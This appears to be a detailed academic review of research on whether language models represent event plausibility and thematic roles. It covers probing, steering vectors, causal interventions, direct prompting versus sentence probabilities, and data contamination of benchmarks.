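A transformer processes a sentence in layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token (1,024 numbers in BERT-large) and passes it on to the next layer. To find out whether a layer carries information about plausibility, researchers run many sentences through the model and record one vector per sentence from that layer. They then train a simple classifier, a probe, to sort the vectors into plausible and implausible. The language model itself stays the same. For a vector $h$, a linear probe computes

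$$P(\text{plausible}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's answer depends only on how far a sentence's activation lies along that direction.

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a more powerful one might learn the task on its own instead of detecting what the model has already computed. Even a linear probe has hundreds or thousands of weights and can fit a small set of sentences by chance. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes two checks: training the probe on randomized activations and training it with randomized labels. Accuracy should fall sharply in both cases.

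If a probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information that separates them, but that information need not be knowledge of events. In the example of the teacher and the laptop, information about whether the agent is alive would be enough. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses this information to predict words.

When Kauf and colleagues probed BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, one of their controls was to keep the plausible and implausible versions of each event together, in either the training data or the test data. A probe that uses only which words a sentence contains gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them right and scores 50 percent. They don't mention also keeping items with closely related wording together. If they didn't, training on "The instructor purchased the computer" could have made "The teacher bought the laptop" easier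 to classify.

They also tested some probes on a type of sentence missing from the training data. To estimate a ceiling on probe performance, they trained the same classifier on people's average plausibility ratings instead of activations. The ceiling is necessary because a probe must label each sentence separately, using one cutoff for all events, which is harder than choosing between two sentences. Even a classifier trained on human ratings can mislabel sentences, because people may rate the implausible version of one event higher than the plausible version of another.

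### Plausible and implausible sentences

Kauf and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. For the two masked models, they used the vector of a marker that precedes every sentence. For the autoregressive models, they added an end-of-text marker after the sentence, because only the last position has access to all the words.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
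| A person and a thing | A person and a thing | At the ceiling in late layers, and in some models in middle layers |
| Two living participants | Two living participants | Above chance only in later layers, and mostly below the ceiling |
| A person and a thing | Two living participants | Less accurate than on a person and a thing |
| Two living participants | A person and a thing | About as accurate as on two living participants |
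| Active only, or passive only | The other form | Below chance in early layers, sometimes at chance in late ones |
| Active and passive | Active and passive | As accurate as probes for a single form |

The first two rows show the same gap as the models' sentence scores. If the models fully encoded who usually tutors whom but their probabilities didn't reflect it, the probes should have come closer to the ceiling on those sentences. However, a linear probe at one position could miss information stored in another form.

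Probes transferred between the two groups in only one direction. A probe trained on teachers and laptops can succeed by detecting a living agent, but that cue is useless for nannies and boys, who are all alive. A probe trained on nannies and boys must use a different cue, which also works to some extent for teachers and laptops. The models therefore seem to represent a form of plausibility that is not just animacy. Kauf and colleagues conclude from the failed transfer that selectional restrictions have their own representation, which is compatible with this interpretation.

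The below-chance results for active and passive sentences could arise if an early layer records only whether the first noun is alive. A living first noun marks the plausible version in the active ("The teacher bought the laptop") but the implausible version in the passive ("The teacher was bought by the laptop"), so a probe trained on actives would be wrong on every passive.

Training on both forms would not fix this if the layer merely recorded two separate facts, the animacy of the first noun and the form of the sentence. The right answer depends on their combination:

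| First noun | Form | Event |
|---|---|---|
| living | active | plausible |
| inanimate | active | implausible |
| living | passive | implausible |
| inanimate | passive | plausible |

No linear classifier can get more than three of these four rows right from word order and sentence form alone, because it can only add the two together. The probes trained on both forms did as well as those trained on one, so the models must already have combined word order with sentence form by the late layers. This is better evidence that the models work out roles than the high correlation between active and passive scores is.

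Plausibility is also largely separate from grammaticality in the activations. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect grammatical errors in plausible sentences scored, on average, only about one percentage point lower on implausible ones.

### How similar are two sentences with opposite roles?

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* controls for plausibility by using events in which either participant could be the agent. In the first of its two experiments, the researchers compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and with a swapped version, "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the syntax. They measured the cosine similarity between the sentences' activation vectors in BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama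 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The researchers also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 100, and kept the answers of 117. People judged the passive more similar to the original than the swapped sentence was. They rated the swapped sentence about as different from the original as a passive with the roles reversed and every main word replaced by a near-synonym.

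A cosine compares whole vectors, so it shows what dominates them and not everything they contain. For example, suppose a vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts, with a length of 5 for the words, 3 for the syntax and 1 for the roles. Swapping the nouns reverses the part for the roles, and changing to the passive replaces the part for the syntax with one perpendicular to it. The cosines with the original are then

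$$\text{swapped: } \frac{25 + 9 - 1}{35} = 0.94 \qquad \text{passive: } \frac{25 + 0 + 1}{35} = 0.74$$

This matches the models' pattern, yet a linear probe could identify the roles without error. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the researchers collected considered judgments from people but measured activations in the models. Recordings of people's brain activity might also show a strong effect of syntax.

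The second experiment therefore tested whether any part of the vector encoded roles. The researchers wrote 50 sets of sentences about one participant giving something to another. Each set used 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and included a version of each with the roles reversed. A linear classifier used the difference between two sentences' vectors to predict whether the roles were the same or reversed. The researchers trained it on 10 structures and tested it on the other two, for each of the 66 ways to choose those two.

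Accuracy was often above chance but mostly below 60 percent. It was highest in the fifth layer of GPT-2, where the average was 59 to 67 percent (95 percent interval). Accuracy in that layer ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the two test structures, and about a third of the combinations were at or below chance. For comparison, about 70 percent of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

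The design may have made the task harder. If some activation were 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is, its difference between two sentences would be 0 for matching roles and either 2 or −2 for reversed ones, so no single cutoff could separate the two cases. Whether this affected the results depends on the order of subtraction. The task was sometimes solvable, as the score of 99.5 percent shows.

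Results were clearer for the attention heads. The researchers applied the same kind of classifier to the attention that each head in BERT assigns between the main words of a sentence. They left out the other models, in which a word can't attend to later words. Many of BERT's 144 heads did better than chance after a correction for multiple tests, and the best reached 79 percent accuracy. Its accuracy stayed between 78 and 80 percent however much the two sentences differed in syntax. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient across most structures, including passives and clefts. A head that only attended to the subject or the nearest noun would not show this pattern.

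### Reading the participants directly

A more direct test is to train probes to identify which word fills each role. Zhang and McCoy (2026) did this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* for the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the activations at the full stop. They chose the nouns from 77 occupations. The probes were highly accurate for Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B, GPT-OSS 20B and three models specialized for representing whole texts.

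Zhang and McCoy propose that the models store each word together with its role. If a vector were only the sum of its words' vectors, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would be identical. In their account, the vector is instead a transformed version of

$$f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

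where $f$ is a vector for a word, $r$ is a vector for a role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. An approximation of this form explained over 60 percent of the variance in the three language models' activations. But every sentence had the same active structure, so "subject" always meant the second word. The probes could succeed on word position alone, which the 12 structures of the earlier experiment had varied.

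Another approach treats a role as a set of properties. In the linguist David Dowty's theory, a typical agent acts on purpose, is aware of the event and causes a change, while a typical patient undergoes one. Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2024), in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models*, used human ratings of 14 such properties for participants in ordinary English sentences. They trained a linear mapping from a verb's activations to the ratings and tested it on unseen sentences. For subjects, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.41 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.51 in BERT-large, compared with about 0 when random numbers replaced the activations.

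For direct objects, the correlations were 0.40 in BERT-large, 0.26 in the largest GPT-2 and 0.21 in Pythia. Part of this difference probably arises because the activations were taken at the verb, where autoregressive models like GPT-2 and Pythia have not yet processed an object that comes later. The mapping for subjects also predicted more purpose and awareness for the subject of "Jennifer baked the potatoes" than for the subject of "The potatoes baked", as the theory requires, but people and potatoes differ in these respects regardless of the sentence. A stronger baseline would use word vectors that ignore context.

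### Directions between grades of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, returned to plausibility and directly addressed the pessimistic results from sentence scores. They used the four grades from *Shades of Zero*, in which baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible and baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable. For each pair of grades, they subtracted the activations of the less plausible sentence from those of its more plausible counterpart and averaged the results:

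$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-}) \right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are two sentences that differ only in the ending, and $h$ is the activation vector at the full stop. Lepori and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on these sentences. To classify a new pair, they computed $h \cdot \bar{v}$ for each sentence and labelled the one with the higher value as more plausible. Unlike the earlier probes, this method compares two sentences, so its results can be compared directly with pairwise accuracy.

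They then applied the vectors unchanged to three other datasets, including EventsAdapt and the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probabilities for every pair of grades, sometimes by a wide margin. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where probabilities were better at separating typical events from inconceivable ones.

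The larger models' vectors also reliably distinguished the possible sentence from the impossible one when the impossible one contained a related word. In one such pair, a traveler funds scientific research in the possible sentence and a microscope funds it in the impossible one. The models' probabilities were again higher for the impossible sentence.

A shortcut could work here too. The possible sentence in these pairs always ends in a living thing and the impossible one in an object, so a direction that detected living things at the end of a sentence would be enough. One of the baselines, a general direction of variation in ordinary text, also did well on these pairs. Such a direction would fail on active swapped pairs, where, for example, the plausible version ends in "laptop" and the implausible one in "teacher". The baseline did worse there, and the difference vectors still did well.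 This counts against the shortcut but doesn't exclude it, since Lepori and colleagues used a separate vector for each pair of grades.

The vectors also tracked disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues measured where each sentence lay along three of the vectors and trained a regression on these values to predict how people had categorized the sentence. They tested it each time on a sentence left out of the training. The table gives their examples for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where people judged whether what "someone is about to" do is possible.

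| Event | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

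The regression used three numbers per sentence from the vectors and only one from the probability, which gave the vectors an advantage. But two other baselines with three numbers each also did worse than the vectors, so this advantage doesn't fully explain the result.

To interpret the vectors, Lepori and colleagues compared them with other human ratings. The vector between probable and improbable events correlated well with how likely people thought the events were. The vector between impossible and inconceivable events correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture. The researchers suggest that people may draw this distinction by trying to imagine the event. A simpler explanation is that the inconceivable sentences had abstract endings such as "sigh", which are hard to picture in any sentence.

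These results are good evidence that larger models contain information about possibility that their word probabilities don't reflect, but they don't overturn the finding that those probabilities favor related but impossible words. The two methods use activations from different points in the sentence. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to "microscope" before that word appears in its input, using the activations at the preceding "the". Lepori and colleagues read the activations at the full stop, after the whole sentence. Those activations affect only the predictions for what comes after the full stop, so they don't affect the sentence's score. A model may be able to register that a sentence was impossible without having used that information to predict its last noun.

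### Does the model use what a probe finds?

To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Lepori and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, adding a multiple of a difference vector to the activations at every position while the models continued 30 sentence openings. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma's usual continuations included a spoon and a bottle of milk. With the vector for impossible events added, they included a video game and a snake.

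The vectors did not always work. In one example, Llama still described someone hitting a ball with a bat after the vector for inconceivable events was added. On average, the continuations became less probable under the unaltered model as the vector changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected. But any large disturbance could make a model's output stranger, and the vectors between more distant grades may be longer. Adding random vectors of the same lengths would test this, but the researchers compared the results only with unaltered text.

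Such checks matter because the direction that best separates two groups of sentences often has little effect on the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports this problem with linear probes. When the researchers restricted probes to parts of the activation space that influence the output, the median effect of interventions rose by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell by only 3 percent.

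An intervention can also affect more than the property it targets. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), switching off features that respond to grammatical errors made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as intended, but often changed the probability of grammatical ones about as much. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), adding a vector for plausibility changed whether models judged an argument to be logically valid, and adding a vector for validity changed their judgments of plausibility. The plausibility vector therefore affects these models' answers, but it doesn't represent plausibility alone.

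In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed a method for properties that come in degrees. They edited activations to raise or lower a verb's bias toward one sentence structure, and the models' preference between structures shifted accordingly. The method would also suit plausibility. If a model uses a direction in its activations to represent plausibility, moving the activations along that direction in small steps just before the last noun should gradually change the probability of "traveler" relative to "microscope".

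Zhang and McCoy tested roles by giving models the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". They then replaced the activations at one position and layer with those from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". At some positions, this moved the prediction toward "linguist". Adding a vector computed from their word-and-role formula had almost exactly the same effect. The models therefore use these activations, but the activations may not represent roles, because a model could finish the second sentence by copying the noun that had occurred only once.

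Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle found causal evidence for one ingredient of event knowledge. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared openings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They looked for the connections inside a model that produce this difference. The test was to run the second opening, insert the activations from the first at selected connections, and measure how far the model's preference moved toward people:

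$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's average score for several hundred nouns that refer to people minus its average score for about as many inanimate nouns. A value of 1 means the selected connections account for the whole difference.

In Qwen 3 4B, 1.7 percent of the connections were enough to reach a value of 0.85. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small needed between 7 and 13 percent. Removing only the 20 most important connections brought the value below 0.1 in every model, while removing 20 random ones did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues searched for these connections using only pairs that a model had got right. The models got 45 to 50 percent of the pairs right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

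The connections they found are not a general mechanism for animacy. When the researchers used different sentences and replaced the common nouns with names, the full models still chose correctly in 84 to 94 percent of cases, but the selected connections alone produced the correct choice in only 5 to 52 percent. The task also doesn't require knowledge of whole events. "Inspected" needs a person as its agent and "flooded" needs a cause, whatever the patient is, so the experiment shows a model using what a verb requires of its agent. It doesn't test whether a model combines the verb with the other participant, which it would have to do to expect cement when the agent is a mason and soup when the agent is a cook.

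## Asking models directly, and what newer models do

Most of the evidence on event knowledge comes from the probabilities that base models assign to text, but most people now use language models by typing a question and reading the answer. Developers prepare models for this with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses. Researchers can then ask a model whether "The nanny tutored the boy" or "The boy tutored the nanny" is more plausible, as they would ask a person.

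### What a question removes and what it adds

The frequency of a word such as "battle" affects a sentence's score. When a question contains both sentences and the model only has to answer "1" or "2", the words are part of the input, so their frequency has no direct effect on the probability of either answer.

Asking a model directly could help to explain its low scores for rare nouns such as "captive". A question removes the effect of how rarely writers choose the word, but not any gap in what the model has learned about it, so comparing the model's answers with its sentence scores could help to tell the two apart.

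Models may favor one answer regardless of the sentences, so researchers ask twice, with the sentences in opposite orders. If the plausible sentence comes first in question $q_1$ and second in question $q_2$, the model's preference for it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”} \mid q_1)}{P(\text{“2”} \mid q_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”} \mid q_2)}{P(\text{“1”} \mid q_2)}\right]$$

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when the plausible sentence comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. Its most likely answer is "1" both times, but $\Delta$ is 0.67, so the model still leans toward the plausible sentence.

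A model that is asked directly must also interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the sentences, and give the result in the required form. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested how much this matters with 395 DTFit pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview. They used six models, from a version of Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to GPT-3.5. Comparing the probabilities of the two words nearly always worked at least as well as asking, although the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with one of the questions. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

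However, their questions asked which word was more likely to come next. The correct answer depends on word frequency, just as the probability itself does, so this wording loses the main advantage of asking. A question about plausibility is a fairer test.

### Three models before and after instruction tuning

In 2024, Kauf and colleagues asked models directly about plausibility. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared sentence probabilities with answers to four kinds of question. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on the EventsAdapt pairs with two living participants, on which people score 0.95.

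| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rate plausibility from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Guessing would score 0.25 in the last row, because the model had to accept the plausible sentence and reject the other. Picking ratings at random would score about 0.43, because two random ratings tie one time in seven and a tie doesn't count as correct.

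Instruction tuning made Mistral's probabilities less accurate but made its answers to the best-performing question much more accurate. The tuned model's accuracy on that question was 0.84, hardly better than the 0.82 that the base model reached through probabilities alone, and each figure has a standard error of 0.02. The tuning may therefore have let the model use information it already had to answer questions, without adding much knowledge about events.

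The question that worked best for Mistral did not help Falcon or MPT, which were at chance with all four questions, even after tuning. Yet both models assigned higher probability to the plausible sentence in 71 to 79 percent of the same pairs. Anyone who relied only on their answers would have concluded that they knew nothing about who tutors whom.

Tuning usually had little effect on the probabilities. Across the three models and three sets of pairs, only three of the nine changes were statistically significant. Mistral's drop from 0.82 to 0.73 was by far the largest. Its accuracy on DTFit rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. Most of the loss on pairs with two living participants came from active sentences. An event is equally plausible whether the sentence is active or passive, so the tuned models' probabilities must also depend on the wording.

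### Adding a sentence of context

An event that is odd in isolation can make sense in context. Kauf and colleagues tested this with 100 items from an experiment by Jouravlev and colleagues. One target sentence begins "The girl had a little beak". It follows either "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" or "Anna was definitely a very cute child."

The six models gave the critical word ("beak") a higher probability after the helpful context in 90 to 99 percent of items. For the whole target sentence, the figure was 76 to 84 percent. The sentence continues "and a bright yellow tail", which is easier to predict once "beak" has appeared, whatever the context. The probabilities of the critical words also matched people's judgments of whether the sentences made sense more closely than the models' answers to a direct question did.

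Word relatedness could produce much of this result. "Canary" is related to "beak" and "cute child" isn't, so a model could succeed without inferring that the girl is wearing a costume. Another sentence from the same materials, "The kids were looking at a canary in the pet store", would test this if it came before "The girl had a little beak", because it mentions a canary without implying a costume. A model that tracks the event should give "beak" a lower probability there than after the Halloween sentence.

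### Do larger models answer better?

Kauf and colleagues concluded that probabilities are more reliable than questions, but their models were small by current standards. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that this advantage shrinks as models get larger and train for longer. They compare small models to young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand what the experimenter wants.

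In larger models, direct questions can be more accurate than comparing the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probabilities were more accurate in models below 70 billion parameters, and direct questions were more accurate in models of that size or larger.

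The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a kappa of about 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. A correct answer is therefore not a report of the model's probabilities, and the two can depend on different information.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) suggests why asking models directly sometimes works better than comparing probabilities. It tested whether models know which word to emphasize, as in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" All 17 models, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, did better than chance when scored by probability. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when they had to choose between a sentence with the right emphasis and one with the wrong emphasis.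 Pasternak attributes this to models seldom writing capitals or boldface unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of both sentences. When models are asked to choose, the emphasis is already in the input. Replacing the capitals with random symbols reduced accuracy more for probabilities than for choices, as this explanation predicts.

None of these three comparisons tested events. If the explanation also holds for rare words, a large model should do better when asked about "The milliner adorned the fedora" than its sentence probabilities suggest. EventsAdapt would be a good dataset for testing this because it has two wordings for many events.

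### Rating how well a noun fits a verb

In *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2026) asked models to rate combinations such as "eat" with "restaurant" as its location. They took their tests from four collections of human ratings. They used two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, and two much smaller open ones, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion).

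The prompts varied in three ways, giving eight conditions. The model either rated the fit immediately or first reasoned in steps, listing the noun's properties, the properties the role requires, the roles that would suit the noun, and which properties matched or were missing. It received either the bare words or sentences it had written with them, and it answered with either a number or a category such as "High". The table gives rank correlations with human ratings for bare words and numerical answers. In each cell, the first figure is for immediate answers and the second is for step-by-step reasoning.

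| Ratings | Best earlier model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.29 / 0.41 |
| Instruments | 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| Agents and patients (McRae) | 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.40 |
| Agents, patients and others (Padó) | 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.32 |

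GPT-4 Turbo clearly beat the earlier models on three of the four collections. On the fourth, it at best matched them, with a correlation of 0.59 when it reasoned over sentences it had generated. On the other three, such sentences lowered the closed models' correlations. For instruments, GPT-4 Turbo rated almost every noun above 0.8 out of 1 after reading such sentences, while people's ratings covered the whole range.

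Reasoning usually helped the closed models but had mixed effects on the open ones. Alshemali and colleagues found that the open models often listed the wrong properties, and that early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Differences between prompts can therefore reflect how well a model carries out the procedure as much as its knowledge of events. The newer GPT-4.1 mostly did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, apparently because it avoided very high and very low ratings.

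A correlation of 0.70 is close to the limit, since people agree with one another at roughly 0.65 to 0.75 on these ratings. But each rating concerns only one noun and one verb, so the ratings don't test whether a model changes its expectations for "cut" when the agent is a lumberjack rather than a barber.

### Writing and judging sets of events

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, changes only the agent. Models wrote its sentences, in sets of four, for use in experiments on people. In a set for the verb "catch", the soccer ball, the hands and the soccer field stay the same, while the agent is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

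Six models each did this for 60 verbs. In some conditions, a model worked through the problem in a scratchpad before answering. In others, an evaluating model criticized the set and the first model revised it, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5.1's sets that two evaluating models considered good.

| How GPT-5.1 wrote the sets | Judged by GPT-5.1 | Judged by Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
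| One attempt, no scratchpad | 16.7 | – |
| One attempt, scratchpad | 28.3 | 51.7 |
| Feedback, no scratchpad | 40.0 | – |
| Feedback and scratchpad | 75.0 | 41.7 |

The rise from 16.7 to 75.0 percent overstates how much the model improved at handling events, because a good set also needed a suitable scene and four agents whom a viewer could tell apart in a picture. The share of sets in which all four sentences had the intended plausibility rose less with feedback, from 51.7 to 86.7 percent. GPT-5.1 also judged its own work and appears to have supplied the feedback. Qwen3 rated the revised sets no better than the first attempts, so the revisions may have met GPT-5.1's standards without making the events more convincing to anyone else.

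Human ratings provide a better check on the judging. Eight people rated the 120 sentences in 30 of the sets, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.53 in both cases). It gave the expected grade to 28 of the 30 clearly plausible sentences and 28 of the 30 clearly implausible ones, but to only 17 of the 30 somewhat implausible ones and 9 of the 30 somewhat plausible ones. Even so, no other evaluator did better on the somewhat implausible sentences.

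These middle grades are hard to define. People's ratings varied most for the somewhat implausible events, and most raters placed 43 percent of them on the plausible side of the scale. Many of the model's errors therefore involve labels that people didn't clearly support either.

Baghel and colleagues also used these 120 sentences to compare asking Qwen3 30B questions with measuring the probabilities it assigns. They ranked the four agents in each set by probability and counted how many had the expected rank. Guessing would get 30 right on average.

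| Method | Expected grade, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole sentence | 49 |
| Probability of the words after the agent | 48 |
| Probability of the agent after a description of the event | 58 |
| Direct judgment, without extended reasoning | 77 |

The second method leaves out the agent's own probability, so a common profession such as "doctor" no longer gets an automatic advantage. Leaving it out made almost no difference, so the agent's frequency can't be the main reason for the low scores. Direct judgment did much better, the opposite of what happened with the three models from 2023. But the comparison favored direct judgment, because the evaluator's instructions explained how to tell the grades apart, including how much an agent's job should overlap with the typical one, and there is no way to use such definitions when scoring a sentence by its probability.

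### When an odd event is the expected one

*Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) first repeated the basic plausibility check on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Without context, every model preferred the typical event in every pair, such as digging a hole with a shovel rather than a fork. But the test was small. The published accuracies for the follow-up test imply sets of only 13 and 24 items, and a perfect score on 24 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86 percent.

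They then added contexts that make an unusual event more likely. If Mary never does things the way you'd expect, a fork becomes a reasonable choice instead of a shovel. In reading experiments, people tended to process the unusual tool more easily than the usual one by the end of such a sentence. In most items, the added context raised the probability the models gave to the unusual tool, but the usual one remained more probable on average in all nine models.

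This need not mean that the models misunderstood Mary. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to unusual tools, spread evenly over 100 of them, and 0.1 to "shovel". An unusual tool is then more likely than a shovel, yet "shovel" is still about 14 times as probable as any single unusual tool, such as "fork". Even a model with perfect event knowledge could rank the words this way, so a word's probability is an imperfect measure of how well it fits.

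Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and two Qwen reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to rate from 0 to 100 how expected each ending was. After the description of Mary, the models rated the fork higher. People reading role swaps also reach a better judgment after their first response, and written reasoning gives a model a similar second stage. The models did worse when sentence structure was the only hint of something unusual, as in "What she was digging the hole with was a fork". They rejected the unusual tool in their written reasoning in 88 percent of those cases. The description of Mary also states outright that she does the unexpected, so it may test reading more than knowledge of digging.

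*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) concludes that people successfully use plausibility to resolve an ambiguity in Turkish sentences and that language models do not. In each sentence, a clause could describe either of two nouns, much as "that barked" could in the English phrase "the owner of the dog that barked", and plausibility favored one of them. People chose between the nouns, while the researchers scored the models by the average log probability of matching completions. This test is harder than comparing two complete events because the model has to use plausibility to interpret an ambiguous sentence.

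### Which findings concern outdated models

None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest as of December 2026. Researchers have applied many of the most informative controls only to models that newer ones surpassed years ago.

| Test | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Tempting collocations and rarer nouns | BERT (2018) |
| Clefts | RoBERTa-large (2019) |
| Verbs after swapped roles, as with the waitress and the customer | Models up to GPT-3 (2020) |
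| Related but impossible words, as with the brake and the parking ticket | Base models up to 14 billion parameters (2024 or earlier) |
| Questions about thematic fit | Models up to GPT-4.1 (2025) |
| Writing and judging graded events | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and smaller models |

BERT's preference for a mason mixing soup is weak evidence of what a current model would do. The successes of old models are a better guide, because a far larger model can presumably learn whatever BERT could learn about typical events from 13 gigabytes of text. The errors with related words are harder to dismiss, since they did not disappear as base models grew. But nobody in these experiments asked a large reasoning model whether a brake or an explorer is more likely to write a parking ticket, and it might answer correctly even if its probabilities were still wrong.

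Even the strongest models' raw scores should still depend on word frequency, as those of any good text predictor must.

### Why the controls are hard to repeat

Repeating most of these controls requires log probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial ones don't reveal log probabilities. Without them, researchers can still ask a model questions, but they can't score a swapped pair, subtract word frequency or measure how much the agent changes the probability of the patient. Probes and attention blocking also require access to the model's internal states.

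Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Alshemali and colleagues had used for their main results, so they ran their additional tests on a successor. Open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 avoid both problems, and researchers could run every control on them now.

Another obstacle is that Llama 3.1 may have seen the DTFit test sentences during training, because they have been public since 2018 and the model's training text extends to December 2023. Alshemali and colleagues likewise can't rule out that the closed models were trained on their ratings.

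Training on a test dataset may affect a model's answers to questions more than the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The dataset lists both sentences of each pair, so training on it should make both more probable. But the published files may also state which sentence is plausible or how people rated it, which could help a model answer a question. A high score on an old test is therefore weaker evidence of event knowledge when it comes from a recent model's answers.

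Hu and Levy tested word prediction on news articles from March 2023, which were too recent to be in their models' training text. Researchers could also test event knowledge on unseen text by writing new sentence pairs, collecting human ratings and keeping the pairs private until they had tested the models. Having a model write the pairs would be faster, but it might produce mainly events that are easy for models to classify, so human ratings would still be necessary. If a model did better on published pairs than on new ones that people found equally easy, memorization would be a likely reason.
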